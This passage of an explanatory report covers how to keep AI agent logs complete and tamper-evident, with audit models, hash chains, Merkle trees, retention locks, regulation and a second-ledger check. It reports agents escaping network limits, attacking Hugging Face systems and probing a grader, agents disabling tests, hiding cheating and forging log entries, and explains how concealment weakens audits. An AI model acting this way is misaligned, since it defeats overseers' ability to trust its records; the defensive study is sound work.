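Keeping the ledger complete also made writing to it slower. When two programs wrote at the same time, 9.66% of the entries disappeared without warning, and with eight programs 31.32% did. A lock that admits one writer at a time reduced the loss to zero, but each write then took about 4.5 times as long. Giving every run and every writer its own log, as in the permission table, would avoid most of these conflicts. Searching also became slower as the ledger grew. With 50,000 entries, a redesign cut the time to find the oldest entry from 676 milliseconds to 228, and the time to find a recent one from 164 milliseconds to less than one. Jing estimates that a system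 making a few hundred decisions a day would reach 50,000 entries within a month or two.

Jing worked on a single Windows computer and did not test agents that collude. Jing also checked whether the ledger recorded every decision, but not whether the auditor noticed misconduct in it, so the study is better evidence about controlling actions than about judging them.

### Audits of an agent that can hide evidence

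Even a company with well-divided permissions may be able to examine only a sample of its runs closely. In *When Does Randomized Oversight Align AI Agents That Can Conceal?*, Gans and Holden (2026) use an economic model to show that a larger sample does not always catch more misconduct.

The model assumes that the company writes the agent's objective, including the size of any penalty, and commits in advance to a random method of choosing what to audit. The agent understands the odds and does whatever gives it the best expected result. It can act as authorised or break the rules, and if it breaks them it also decides how much effort to put into hiding the fact. In simplified notation, breaking the rules is worth

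g − k(c) − p × d(c) × S,

where g is the gain, c is the amount of concealment, k(c) is what the concealment costs the agent, p is the chance of an audit, d(c) is the chance that an audit finds the violation despite the concealment, and S is the penalty. If authorised behaviour is worth zero, the agent behaves once p is greater than (g − k(c)) / (d(c) × S) for every amount of concealment open to it.

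In an invented example, the penalty for a violation is 100 points, and an audit always finds the violation unless the agent hides it. Hiding it takes 4 points off the agent's gain and lowers the audit's chance of finding it to 20%. One agent would gain 3 points from cheating and another would gain 10. If the company audits 2% of runs, both cheat openly. If it audits 6%, the first agent stops, because its expected penalty is now 6 points. The second starts hiding its violations, because its expected gain is 4.8 points if it hides them and 4 if it doesn't. The company now audits three times as many runs, but its chance of catching the second agent has fallen from 2% to 1.2%. It would have to audit more than 30% of runs to deter both.

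A larger penalty would reduce the number of audits needed. At 1,000 points, auditing slightly more than 3% of runs would deter both agents. But this works only if some evidence survives. If the same 4 points of effort erased all the evidence, d(c) would be zero, and the agent with 10 points to gain would keep 6 of them regardless of the penalty or the audit rate. This is the economic reason to keep the agent away from its stored log.

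The agent must also be unable to learn in advance which runs the company will audit. If it can find out by spending resources, the company must audit at least a certain share of runs, however large the penalty. The company can reduce this risk by drawing the sample after the runs have finished.

Gans and Holden apply the model to an incident in July 2026, when agents in OpenAI's internal cybersecurity tests escaped their network restrictions and compromised parts of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Many of the agents already had the answers by unauthorised means, but they expected a check on how they had obtained them and kept attacking other systems in search of a way to defeat it. OpenAI's grader made no such check. According to Gans and Holden, the evidence of the main violation withstood the attempts to alter it, but that alone did not deter the agents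 because the penalty was too weak. The agents expected at worst to lose credit for a task, and most of the tasks they discussed were ones that no OpenAI model had ever solved. The grader was also fixed in advance, which made it worth investigating.

Giving an agent some credit for stopping when it cannot finish a task properly would reduce what it gains by cheating. In Gans and Holden's model, this can deter an agent from cheating even if it can erase the evidence. Hochberg (2026), in *Fixed or just hidden?*, reaches a similar conclusion from a separate model of training, in which penalizing detected cheating can lead a system to hide its cheating rather than cheat openly on tasks it is not confident it can solve. Withdrawing the reward for cheating, or rewarding honest reports that a task is impossible, does not always have this effect.

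The two theoretical models agree, but both assume that the AI system responds to rewards and penalties in a fairly orderly way. Nordqvist (2026), in *AI agent audits depend on records the agent cannot erase*, points out that Gans and Holden did not test their proposals in a working company network. Gans and Holden also acknowledge that a stated penalty may not change what an agent prefers, and that an agent may lose nothing by concealing its actions if it uses the company's resources to do so. If it loses nothing, protecting the evidence matters more, because nothing else discourages the agent from hiding what it did.

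### When one company employs everyone

The agent, the storage and the verifier usually belong to the same company, so its managers could order the administrator to delete a log and the security officer to permit it. If the company is determined to deceive, separating these roles internally offers little protection beyond the chance that an employee will refuse or tell somebody.

Separation is still useful against accidents, stolen credentials and individual employees. The engineer in the earlier example, who deleted an awkward passage the evening before grading, would have needed a colleague's help. Separation is weaker when the colleagues are AI agents. According to an industry analysis cited by Jing, people cannot approve their own requests, but agents can do so by passing them through one another. If the agent and the verifier run on the same model, both can make the same mistake even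 when separate accounts stop one from using the other's permissions.

Giving one of the roles to an outsider limits what the company can do alone, but some roles limit it much more than others. An outside verifier that reads whatever logs the company supplies can correct a biased verdict, but the company may already have altered the logs. An outsider with the second retention key can block early deletion, provided that the storage refuses to delete without it. If the outsider also holds copies of the fingerprints, the company can't rewrite old logs unnoticed. If the company gives away only one role, it would do better to choose control over retention, along with the fingerprints, than grading, because another grader can correct a biased verdict later as long as the log survives.

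None of these arrangements shows that the log was complete when the harness wrote it. Developers also decide what outsiders hear about. Hochberg argues that developers should report incidents, fixes and independent checks of the results to an independent body, because developers hold the evidence needed to judge whether a fix worked.

Outside auditors may also depend on the company for the computing capacity to read its records. METR investigated the Hugging Face incident independently, using AI to read about 1,300 agent transcripts, some of them millions of tokens long (a token is a word or part of a word). *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026) recounts that METR had to ask OpenAI repeatedly to raise the limit on how much text it could process, which went from 40 million tokens a minute to 400 million. OpenAI agreed, but a less cooperative company could have slowed the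 investigation without tampering with any logs. An auditor's contract should therefore guarantee enough computing capacity to read the records, as well as permission to open them.

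## Storing the record so that it cannot be rewritten unseen

Dividing the permissions achieves little if the administrator who runs the storage can still edit the logs. A company can protect its logs with write-once storage, which prevents changes until a set date, or with a tamper-evident log, which doesn't prevent changes but lets anyone who checks it detect them.

Detecting tampering is enough if the company can replace the log. If the log of task 137 fails its check, the company can discard the score and run the task again. But if the agent has deleted a customer's database, nobody can rerun the event to get a new log. Logs of real work therefore need write-once storage as well, or at least a copy out of reach of anyone who can alter the original.

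Preventing changes to the stored logs is enough for people who read them directly from storage and trust whoever controls it, as the company's own engineers might. An outsider who receives a copy needs more, because the lock protects only the stored original and the copy may not match it. In *Agent Flight Recorder*, Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026) consider hash chains and write-once storage together sufficient for internal audits. For disputes between organisations, they add an anchor, which is a copy of the latest fingerprint kept where the company cannot change it.

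### Locks an administrator can lift, and locks nobody can

Cloud providers offer write-once storage as a setting, usually called a retention lock. AWS's *Locking objects with Object Lock* describes two modes for Amazon's version. In governance mode, most users cannot delete or overwrite a locked file, but an account with a special permission can if its request explicitly includes an instruction to bypass the lock. Amazon's web console includes that instruction by default, so an administrator with the permission can delete a locked file just by clicking "delete".

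In compliance mode, no user can delete or overwrite the file before its retention date, not even the root user, who otherwise has full control of the account. Nobody can shorten the retention period either, though users with the right permission can extend it. A company that is unsure how long it will need its logs should start with the shortest period it can accept and extend it later. If the date depends on a future event, such as the withdrawal of the model, the company can leave the date unset and start the period when the event happens.

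AWS also offers a legal hold, which locks a file indefinitely and suits logs that an auditor is about to examine, but any user with permission to place a hold can also remove it, so it offers little protection against an administrator.

Even a compliance lock leaves some ways to interfere:

- **Covering the log with another version.** The lock protects one version of a file. Someone can upload an altered log under the same name, and the storage keeps both but treats the new one as current. An ordinary delete request also appears to succeed, because it hides the file behind a marker while the locked version survives. A grader that asks for the log of task 137 by name could get the altered version or nothing, so it should ask for the original by its version number.
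- **Closing the account.** According to AWS, this is the only way to delete a compliance-locked file early. The company would lose everything else in the account, but if the account holds only logs, that may be a price worth paying. A second copy in an outsider's account removes the temptation.
- **Acting before the lock applies.** If the harness keeps the log on its own disk and uploads it when the run ends, the log has no protection while the agent is working. Uploading small batches during the run shortens this period.
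- **Stopping the log or writing false entries.** A lock does not make the harness write anything, and it preserves false entries as well as true ones.

### How a hash chain exposes an edit

In a hash chain, each entry's fingerprint depends on the one before:

hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁, i, eᵢ),

where H is the hash function, eᵢ is the entry, i is its number and hᵢ₋₁ is the previous fingerprint. The first entry uses an agreed starting value. Kodathala (2026), in *aiAuthZ*, uses this construction in a gateway that decides which tool calls an agent may make and logs every decision. Including the number helps a checker to tell a missing entry from an edited one.

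Suppose the log of task 137 has four entries, and the second shows the agent switching off a failing test. An engineer rewrites that entry to show the agent only reading the test. The table gives the stored fingerprints at each stage of the cover-up. These are invented four-character values; a real fingerprint from SHA-256, a common hash function, has 64 characters.

| Entry | Original log | Engineer edits entry 2 | Engineer also replaces its fingerprint | Engineer recomputes the rest |
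|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Agent opens the login code | 7c1f | 7c1f | 7c1f | 7c1f |
| 2. Agent switches off a test | 09ab | 09ab | b630 | b630 |
| 3. Agent changes the login code | e4d2 | e4d2 | e4d2 | 2f77 |
| 4. Agent reports success | 51b8 | 51b8 | 51b8 | c90e |
| Result of the check | Passes | Fails at entry 2 | Fails at entry 3 | Passes |

After the first edit, the checker hashes the new text of entry 2 and gets b630, which doesn't match the 09ab in the log. If the engineer replaces 09ab with b630, the check fails at entry 3 instead, because the harness used 09ab to calculate that entry's fingerprint. Once the engineer has also recomputed the fingerprints of entries 3 and 4, the chain is consistent and the check passes.

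Recomputing a chain requires no secret and very little time. A log of 10,000 entries would take about half a second at the 48 microseconds per entry that Bindschaedler and colleagues measured for their own recorder. The only remaining sign of the fraud is that the last fingerprint has changed from 51b8 to c90e, and nobody will notice unless someone kept a copy of the old value, called the anchor, where the engineer could not replace it. The anchor also exposes two simpler frauds: editing the last entry, which has no later entry to check it against, and cutting entries off the end, which leaves a shorter but valid chain.

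A chain can also fail its check when nobody has tampered with it. Two programs may save the same entry with its fields in a different order, which changes its hash. Both systems avoid this by putting each entry in a standard format before hashing it.

In *Secure Audit Logs to Support Computer Forensics* (1999), Bruce Schneier and John Kelsey protected old entries with a secret key that changes after each entry. The logging machine uses the key to authenticate an entry, hashes the key to produce the next one, and erases the old key. A trusted computer elsewhere holds the first key and can recompute all the others. An intruder who takes over the machine at entry 3 finds the current key but cannot recover the earlier keys from it, so they cannot forge new versions of entries 1 and 2.

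From entry 3 onwards, the intruder can write anything. Bindschaedler and colleagues acknowledge the same limit in their system, which protects entries written before a takeover but cannot guarantee that later ones are true. Schneier and Kelsey's method is also less useful against a dishonest operator than against an intruder. An operator that secretly kept the first key could forge the entire log, although an outside anchor taken before the forgery would expose it.

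### Who should hold the anchor

Bindschaedler and colleagues compare four kinds of anchor.

| Anchor | Whom or what its users must trust | Who can check it | Cost per entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed fingerprint | The holder of the signing key | Anyone with the matching public key | Negligible |
| Transparency log, a public append-only list | The organisation that runs the list | Anyone with a proof from the list | Low |
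| Timestamping authority, a service that certifies when a fingerprint existed | The authority | Anyone with its certificate | Low |
| Public blockchain | The continued running of the blockchain | Anyone with the entry and its proof | Medium |

If the company holds the signing key, a signed fingerprint doesn't stop it from rewriting the log, because it can sign a new one. The other three anchors depend on someone else. Bindschaedler and colleagues argue that a public blockchain is worth using when the parties haven't agreed in advance on an intermediary they both trust. In the coding-agent test, the company and its outside auditor already have a relationship, so the company could send the auditor the last fingerprint of each log, which comes to 16 kilobytes for all 500 logs.

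The timing of an anchor matters as much as who holds it. The company can rewrite the log undetected until it sends a fingerprint, so a fingerprint sent a week after the run cannot expose changes made during that week. An operator might also delay sending it on purpose. The auditor should therefore agree on a schedule with the company and treat a late fingerprint as a reason to look more closely.

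### Checking one entry among a million

A hash chain is inconvenient for an auditor who wants to check a single entry. To connect it to the anchored fingerprint, the auditor has to recompute every later link, which requires all the later entries, and these may contain other customers' data. A Merkle tree solves this problem by combining fingerprints in pairs. If f₁ to f₄ are the fingerprints of four entries, the tree ends in a single fingerprint called the root:

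root = H(H(f₁, f₂), H(f₃, f₄)).

To prove that entry 2 is in the log, the company supplies the entry along with f₁ and the combined fingerprint H(f₃, f₄). The auditor hashes entry 2 to get f₂, combines it with f₁, combines the result with H(f₃, f₄), and compares the outcome with the anchored root. This is called an inclusion proof, and it requires the auditor to read only entry 2.

Doubling the size of the log adds only one fingerprint to the proof. A log of one million entries needs about 20 fingerprints, since 2²⁰ is slightly more than a million. At 32 bytes each, they take up 640 bytes. *Right to History* (Zhang, 2026), which describes a logging system for agents on personal computers, reports a measured proof size of 448 bytes, or 14 fingerprints, for a log of 10,000 entries. It also cites Scott Crosby and Dan Wallach, who developed tree structures of this kind for tamper-evident logs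 in 2009 and needed about 3 kilobytes of proof for a log of 80 million events.

A consistency proof shows that a longer log still begins with the same entries as an earlier version. Suppose the auditor keeps the root of the first four entries, R₄, and the log then grows to eight. The new root is

R₈ = H(R₄, S),

where S is the combined fingerprint of the four new entries. The company supplies S, and the auditor checks that R₄ and S really produce R₈. If the company changed entry 2 in the meantime, the first half of its tree no longer produces R₄ and the calculation fails. Logs of other lengths need a few more fingerprints, but the proof stays short, and the auditor needs to keep only the last root.

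Certificate Transparency uses both proofs in public logs of all the certificates issued to websites, which now number in the billions. Websites use these certificates to prove their identity, and the logs make it easier to discover when a mistaken or dishonest issuer has given one to an impostor. The organisation running a log could still keep two versions and show them to different people. Each version would pass its own checks, so those people would discover the deception only if they compared roots. A company could do the same with the log of task 137, showing one version to its auditor and another to a customer.

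A Merkle tree is no harder to rebuild than a hash chain. Zhang acknowledges that a user with full control of the computer could stop the logging program, change the stored entries and build a new tree. Checking a tree takes less computation, but its root must still be anchored somewhere outside that user's control.

### What Agent Flight Recorder measured

Bindschaedler and colleagues built a system that combines these methods. It chains the entries, builds a Merkle tree for every batch of 100, links each tree's root Mₜ to the previous batches by calculating Rₜ = H(Mₜ, Rₜ₋₁), and publishes Rₜ on a blockchain. To see what each part contributes, the researchers tampered with a simulated log of 10,000 events at ten positions, including the last two, and counted how often a check detected the tampering.

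| Tampering | Plain log | Hash chain | Chain and Merkle trees | Chain, trees and anchor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Editing an entry | 0% | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Deleting an entry | 0% | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Swapping entries | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Keeping a second version of the log | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |

The hash chain missed only edits to the last entry, which the researchers had deliberately included among their ten positions, so the 90% does not mean that one edit in ten would normally escape. The Merkle trees caught edits to that entry because the sealed batch contained its fingerprint. An attacker who could also rebuild the batch would escape detection until the check reached an anchor. No check raised a false alarm.

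These protections add little delay compared with most tool calls, which take far longer than recording an event. With all of them switched on, recording an event took a median of 48 microseconds and used 512 bytes, against 20 microseconds and 272 bytes for a plain log. The slowest 1% of events took about 30 milliseconds because the system stopped to seal a batch and sign the anchor, but a working system could do that in the background. Most of the measurements come from simulated agents. A replay of five real runs of a coding agent, with 38 events in all, showed the same pattern with shorter times.

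The price of anchoring depends mainly on the blockchain. For 100,000 events in batches of 100, the estimate is $6,885 on Ethereum's main network and $2.30 on a cheaper network built on top of it. At one event a second, batches of 100 leave at most about 100 seconds of the log open to rewriting. Batches of ten would reduce that to ten seconds and cost $22.95 on the cheaper network. The researchers measured the computing work on a test network but assumed the prices, which fluctuate. On the same assumptions, anchoring each of the company's 500 logs once on the cheaper network would cost a little over a dollar in total.

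None of this recovers a lost log. If the company loses the contents of the entries and has no other copy, the anchor proves that a log existed but not what was in it.

### Erasing personal data without breaking the chain

An agent's log may contain customers' names, addresses or messages, and the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) can require the company to erase them. Deleting the entries would break the chain, and a compliance lock would block the deletion anyway. Kodathala therefore chains a fingerprint of the content and stores the content separately in encrypted form, as do Bindschaedler and colleagues. The company can then erase the content without changing the chain.

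In aiAuthZ, the gateway clears the encrypted content of entries older than the retention period and marks them as redacted, but never deletes the entries. The chain still passes its check because the fingerprints do not depend on the encrypted text. Each redaction is added to the chain as a new entry, so a company cannot erase content to hide misconduct without leaving a record of the erasure.

Kodathala calls this crypto-erasure, a term that usually means destroying the encryption key. aiAuthZ instead deletes the encrypted text from the database. This leaves any backups or write-once copies intact, and a compliance lock prevents the company from deleting them. Destroying the key would make every copy unreadable at once, but aiAuthZ protects all the sensitive data with a single master key, so everyone's records would be erased.

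Agent Flight Recorder encrypts each event with its own key. It calculates a key for each batch from one master secret, then a key for each event from the batch key. An auditor investigating three events can receive those three keys and read nothing else. Bindschaedler and colleagues warn that deleting an event's key is not enough to erase the event, because the company could recalculate the key from the batch key. They recommend destroying the batch key or re-encrypting it. But anyone with the master secret could recalculate the batch key too. A company that expects erasure requests would do better to generate a random key for each customer and keep those keys out of write-once storage, where it could not destroy them.

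Even after the key is erased, the fingerprint of a short text, such as a phone number, can reveal the text, because anyone can hash every possible number and look for a match. Adding a random value to the text before hashing prevents this, as long as the company destroys the random value along with the key. According to Bindschaedler and colleagues, whether erasing keys satisfies the GDPR depends on the jurisdiction, the retention policy and what the remaining data reveal.

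After erasure, a verifier can still confirm that the log had a second entry and when the harness wrote it, but can no longer judge what the agent did.

### What the law requires

A 1997 rule from the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) let brokers keep electronic records only in write-once form. In the SEC's *Statement on Final Rule Amendments to Electronic Recordkeeping Requirements*, the agency's chair compared this to burning a CD. In October 2022, the SEC amended Rule 17a-4(f) so that brokers may instead use a system that allows changes, if it keeps a complete audit trail. The amended rule, which brokers have had to comply with since May 2023, lets many firms use the systems they already have, according to the SEC's *Amendments to Electronic Recordkeeping Requirements for Broker-Dealers* (2023).

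The rule, as given in FINRA's *SEA Rule 17a-4 and Related Interpretations*, requires the audit trail to include every modification and deletion, its date and time and, where applicable, the person responsible. The firm must also be able to re-create the original record. A hash chain alone would meet neither version of the rule, because it does not block changes and cannot restore the original records. Both versions also require a backup system or other redundancy, and automatic verification that the firm's system stores records completely and accurately.

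Under the SEC's rule, the audit trail does not have to cover drafts. WilmerHale's *SEC Adopts Amendments to Electronic Recordkeeping Requirements for Broker-Dealers* (2022) gives the example of a broker's daily record of trades, which needs an audit trail, but not for each update during the day. A company applying this rule to its agents should leave out the exemption for drafts, since the intermediate steps are most of the evidence about what an agent did.

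Regulators have also penalized brokers for failing to store records at all, which a retention lock would not have prevented. According to Sidley's *What to Expect in SEC Rulemaking*, regulators have imposed more than $1.1 billion in penalties since 2022 on firms that failed to preserve business messages sent over unofficial channels. The SEC now plans to narrow the range of communications that firms must keep.

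The EU's AI Act applies to AI more directly. Article 12 requires high-risk AI systems to "technically allow for the automatic recording of events", and Article 19 requires the logs to be kept for at least six months. These duties were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but the EU has postponed them. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act and 2 August 2028 for the products covered by Annex I. Bindschaedler and colleagues note that Article 12 does not require cryptographic protection against tampering.

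Other rules are stricter about alteration or require longer retention. *Verifiable Agent Conversation Records* (Birkholz, Heldt and Steele, 2026) collects several of them for a proposed standard format for agent logs.

| Rule | Applies to | Minimum retention | Protection against changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| SEC Rule 17a-4(f) | US brokers | Depends on the record | Write-once storage or a full audit trail |
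| EU AI Act | High-risk AI systems | 6 months, possibly longer in finance | No cryptographic method prescribed |
| PCI DSS 4.0 | Payment card industry | 12 months, 3 of them immediately accessible | Tamper-proof audit trail |
| FedRAMP | Cloud services for US federal agencies | 12 months active, then 18 in cold storage | Protection from modification |

Birkholz and colleagues recommend keeping agent logs for at least 12 months, signing them and archiving them in write-once storage. Their proposal was a working draft for the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), an internet standards body. It was not binding and expired in August 2026. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* quotes a separate IETF draft on agent authorization that would require audit records to be tamper-evident.

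The standards bodies ISO and IEC have been preparing a standard for AI system logging, ISO/IEC 24970. In October 2026, *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* described standards bodies as still drafting guidance on logging. It also found that the available documents specify what a system should record or make possible, but not which records would settle a particular claim about an agent. So a company that wants to show an auditor that nobody rewrote the log of task 137 has to agree with the auditor beforehand on the anchor, its schedule and the check that will count as proof.

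## Checking that the record is complete and true

Write-once storage and hash chains preserve whatever the harness wrote, including anything false. Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Hearsay*, tested this on aider, an open-source coding agent. They added a hash chain to the record that aider's harness keeps, then made the harness write false records in 28 runs. In 14 runs it left out the model's reply, and in the other 14 it added a paragraph the model never wrote, which reported that every test had passed. All 28 records passed the hash-chain check because nobody had changed them after the harness wrote them.

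*Auditable Agents* (2026) grades the protection of a record as 0 (none), 1 (append-only), 2 (hash-chained) or 3 (signed). Aider's false records had reached level 2, and signing them would have raised them to level 3 even though they were false. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* applies two tests from financial auditing to AI agents, completeness and occurrence, which means that the recorded events happened. A record must pass both to be complete and true. Aider's records fail on occurrence because they contain invented paragraphs, and on completeness because replies are missing.

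### Two histories that fit the same records

Suppose an auditor is checking the claim that a company's coding agent never switched off a failing test, and has only the harness's log. The log would be identical if the agent never did this or if it did so once and the harness left out the entry, so any rule the auditor applies to the log must give the same verdict in both cases. "Supported" would be wrong if the entry was left out, and "contradicted" would be wrong if the agent never switched off a test. A sound rule, meaning one that never gives a wrong verdict, must therefore return "undecidable".

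This is the central argument of *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*. It applies whenever a violation could have happened without changing any record that an independent party wrote. Signatures, hash chains and outside anchors don't help, because they protect only the entries that the harness submitted, not any it left out.

The proof assumes that the audited party may omit actions but never invents them. The aider experiment shows that a harness can do both. If entries can be invented, more histories fit the same log, so the claim is harder to support.

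A more practical objection is that auditors rarely demand certainty. They work from samples and accept a small risk of error, and the proof doesn't cover either practice. That is a fair reason not to discard every log that might be incomplete. But to know that the risk is small, the auditor needs some idea of how often entries go missing, which has to come from outside the log.

In the chapter's terms, a claim is auditable once four things are fixed before anyone sees the evidence: the policy and its version, the actions and period covered, the records required and who writes them, and the rule for reaching a verdict. In an invented example, a firm whose agent emails documents states that "a person approves every external email". The auditable version covers every email with an attachment that the agent sent outside the firm in March. Each must fall within a grant, which is a permission that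 a signed-in person approved beforehand for that recipient and attachment. The agent writes its own log, an authorization server records the grants, and a mail gateway records every delivery.

| Evidence | Finding |
|---|---|
| The agent's settings include an approval step | The claim about March is undecidable, because settings do not show what the agent sent |
| First email: all three records agree on recipient and attachment, and a person approved the grant | This email complied |
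| Second email: the gateway delivered it, the agent's log shows a click on "confirm" in its own chat window, and the complete grant log holds no grant | This email broke the policy, so the claim about March is contradicted |
| Third email: the agent's log names no grant, and the server has lost its log for that hour | Undecidable for this email, because the grant may have been in the lost log |
| The gateway delivered four emails, but the agent's signed and hash-chained log lists three | Undecidable for the extra email, because a person may have sent it from the same account |

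One proven violation is enough to contradict the claim. To support it, the auditor would need to match every delivery in March to a grant and know that every email leaving the firm had to pass through the gateway. When the verdict is "undecidable", the chapter advises auditors to name the record that would have settled the question, so that the firm can keep it next time.

### What harnesses leave out

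Few coding agents have anything like the mail gateway. Dai and colleagues examined sixteen agent frameworks, including Codex, Gemini CLI and OpenHands, and found that only the harness writes the record in all of them. Thirteen keep nothing that an outsider could check without trusting the harness. The other three keep an append-only log, but the harness writes it and, in one case, also calculates its checksum.

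An AI model made these judgments by reading the source code and quoting the lines it relied on. A model from another developer agreed on fifteen of the sixteen and gave partial credit on the last, where the first model had given none. Neither model found a framework whose record an outsider could check without trusting the harness. The researchers' human reviewers did not check this property.

Records can mislead even when nobody intends them to. SWE-agent, a widely used harness, accepts one tool call at a time. If the model sends more than one in a reply, the harness rejects the reply and prompts the model for a single call, but leaves both the reply and the rejection out of the saved record. It does the same when a call includes an unsupported setting. In 19 of 28 runs with OpenAI's GPT-5.5, the record lacked at least one tool call. Across all 28 runs, 37 of the model's 412 calls (9%) were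 missing.

SWE-agent never ran the calls it refused, so these gaps hide only what the model tried to do, but those attempts still matter to a verifier. If the model had asked to delete the test for task 137 along with two other actions, SWE-agent would have refused all three, and a monitor reading the record would have seen no sign of the attempt. Of the study's 365 unaltered records, 33 would have misled a reader, nearly all of them from SWE-agent, and nothing in those 33 distinguished them from the others.

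### What a careful reader can tell

Dai and colleagues tested whether a good enough reader would notice a false record. They had five harnesses run fourteen coding tasks twice each and gave the 140 records to three AI models. The models also received the output of the failing test and the agent's final changes to the code, which the researchers had recorded separately. They had to name the fault in the software, say whether anyone had altered the record, and quote the passages that supported their answers. For the question about alterations, the researchers copied 115 of the records and removed, changed or added one entry in each copy.

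| Reader | Named the fault | Flagged altered copies | Flagged unaltered originals | Evidence it called corroborated | Evidence actually corroborated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 91% | 49% | 5% | 87% | 69% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 74% | 85% | 42% | 96% | 41% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 81% | 49% | 20% | 94% | 48% |
| Human panels, by majority | 11 of 14 tasks | 37% | 10% | Not measured | Not measured |

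The records were clearly useful, since none of the models named the fault in more than 17% of runs with only the final code. Detecting alterations was much harder. Gemini caught the most but also flagged more than 40% of the unaltered records, so an auditor could not rely on its alarms. Claude Sonnet 5 raised few false alarms but missed about half of the alterations, and it did no better on large alterations than on small ones.

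The researchers refined the alterations over five rounds, until Claude Sonnet 5, shown both copies side by side, could pick the altered one only 57.5% of the time. Cruder tampering would presumably be easier to spot.

All three reader models also overstated the share of their evidence that was corroborated, by 18 to 55 percentage points. The standard was lenient, since any passage other than the agent's own words counted as corroborated, even tool output that the harness had saved. In one record, a tool's output confirmed that a test file was unchanged, and the agent then wrote that all checks had passed. Only the tool's output counted. A fixed rule classified the passages, and human reviewers agreed with it on 82 of 100 sampled passages.

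The researchers also asked two of the models directly whether the records from the aider experiment were faithful. Claude Sonnet 5 called 7 of the 14 records with a missing reply unfaithful, but it said the same of 5 of the 13 honest ones. DeepSeek suspected more honest records than incomplete ones. Both models did better with the invented paragraph, which claimed a test run that appeared nowhere else in the record. Claude Sonnet 5 flagged all 14 of these records and DeepSeek flagged 11. But when asked only what had happened in the run, Claude Sonnet 5 quoted the invented paragraph every time as the agent's own report.

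A more capable model might catch more of the alterations, as long as text in the record doesn't manipulate it. But it could not recover what SWE-agent drops, because the remaining messages read as if nothing had come between them.

### A second account of the same run

*Hearsay* addresses this problem by having a process separate from the harness keep a second record. Any harness has to send messages to the model and run programs on a computer, and the separate process can record both without the harness's cooperation. Dai and colleagues call this second record a ledger.

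1. All traffic between the harness and the model passes through a logging proxy, a relay that saves each request and each reply.
2. On the computer where the agent works, another program logs every process that starts, every file that changes, and the exit code of each process, a number that shows whether it succeeded.
3. These entries go into an append-only, hash-chained ledger that the harness cannot change, and a public service timestamps the latest fingerprint.
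4. A small program copies the harness's record as it grows, so that any later edit shows up as a difference from the copy.
5. After the run, a script splits the record into units. A unit is one piece of text from the model, the contents of one tool call, or one tool output.
6. The script looks for each of the ledger's units in the record. Any that are missing are omissions.
7. It then looks for each of the record's units in the ledger. Any that are missing there are inventions or altered text.

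Step 6 finds the tool calls that SWE-agent refused, because the model sent them through the proxy. Step 7 finds that the model never sent the paragraph aider invented. Both comparisons look for matching text and need no judgment from an AI model. The basic system takes about 230 lines of code, plus 15 to 26 lines for each record format.

Some formats also need exemptions, because a harness may legitimately write text that never reaches the model. The most common example is the last tool output of a run, which the harness can't send before the run ends. Without an exemption, step 7 would flag this output in every record.

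The researchers tested the comparison under increasingly realistic conditions. In the table, a false alarm means that step 7 flagged an unaltered record.

| Test | Alterations found | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Aider's deliberately false records | 28 of 28 | 0 of 28 honest aider records |
| First set of altered copies, with the originals available for comparison | 98 of 115 | Not measurable |
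| Records from new runs, each read alone, in five formats | 109 of 115 | 37 of 115, or 1 of 115 with later exemptions |
| GPT-5.5 runs on three harnesses, with all rules fixed beforehand | 64 of 66 | 0 of 84 |
| GPT-5.5 runs on two more harnesses, under the same rules | 52 of 56 | 0 of 56 |

The fall from 37 false alarms to one is weak evidence, because the researchers wrote some of the exemptions after reading those records. Most of the 37 were about final tool outputs, which the researchers had exempted beforehand in only one format. The GPT-5.5 runs are a fairer test, since the researchers fixed every rule and exemption before the first run. Step 6 reported missing units in 15 of the 84 unaltered records, but these reports were correct because SWE-agent had dropped those tool calls.

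Rules that never raise a false alarm might be too loose. To check, the researchers compared 199 unaltered records with the ledger of a different run, and the rules flagged every one.

For one of the two additional harnesses, the scoring script that the researchers had prepared could not properly read the database export and found only three of the eight omissions. The researchers then decoded the export and found all eight. The figure of 52 is based on this corrected count.

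The researchers also gave an AI model the rules and asked it to add one false entry to each of 100 records without being detected, in two rounds of 50. The original check missed 35 of them. The researchers repaired the check after the first round, and the repaired version missed none in the second. The extra strictness had a small drawback, as a similar version flagged 2 of 21 unaltered records from one harness that the original had passed.

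Running a second writer adds little overhead. The proxy added about one millisecond to each model call. The ledger and one copy of the record together need only 1.08 times the space of the record. In practice they took up 2.78 times the space, because two of the harnesses rewrite their whole file at every step and the copying program kept every version.

The ledger is less useful as extra reading for an AI verifier. When the researchers gave it to the three models along with the other material, the share of runs in which the models named the fault changed by no more than about two percentage points. The researchers did not ask the models to use the ledger to look for alterations, so it might still help with that task. A company can avoid this uncertainty by running the comparison as a script and giving its grader the list of differences.

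### When both accounts repeat the same falsehood

A harness could also send the model false results. If it changes a failed test result to a pass before sending it on, the proxy logs the false result, and the harness's record matches that log. Dai and colleagues built such a harness and ran it on fourteen tasks, eleven of which had a failed result to change. Checking exit codes caught the change in all eleven and raised no alarms on fourteen runs without tampering.

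In two of those runs, the agent never fixed the fault. Claude Sonnet 5 got this right when given only the record, but concluded that the fault was fixed when given the ledger as well. The logs of model traffic repeated the false result, which made it seem to have a second source, although both copies came from the same harness.

An exit code shows that a process failed but not what it printed. If the last output of a run never goes back to the model, someone can change its wording, and the exit code is the only evidence left to check it against. One of the two alterations that the comparison missed on the first three GPT-5.5 harnesses was such a change, from "FAILED" to "PASSED" in the final test output. The comparison also leaves out the prompts that the harness itself writes, because no other party can confirm them.

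The same limit affects the example from task 137 in which the harness cuts off tool output after 10,000 characters. If the harness cuts the output before sending it to the model, the ledger and the record contain the same shortened text, so comparing them reveals no difference. The exit code would show that the test failed, but the error message would be missing from both. A background script is easier to catch, because the ledger lists the processes it started and the files it changed.

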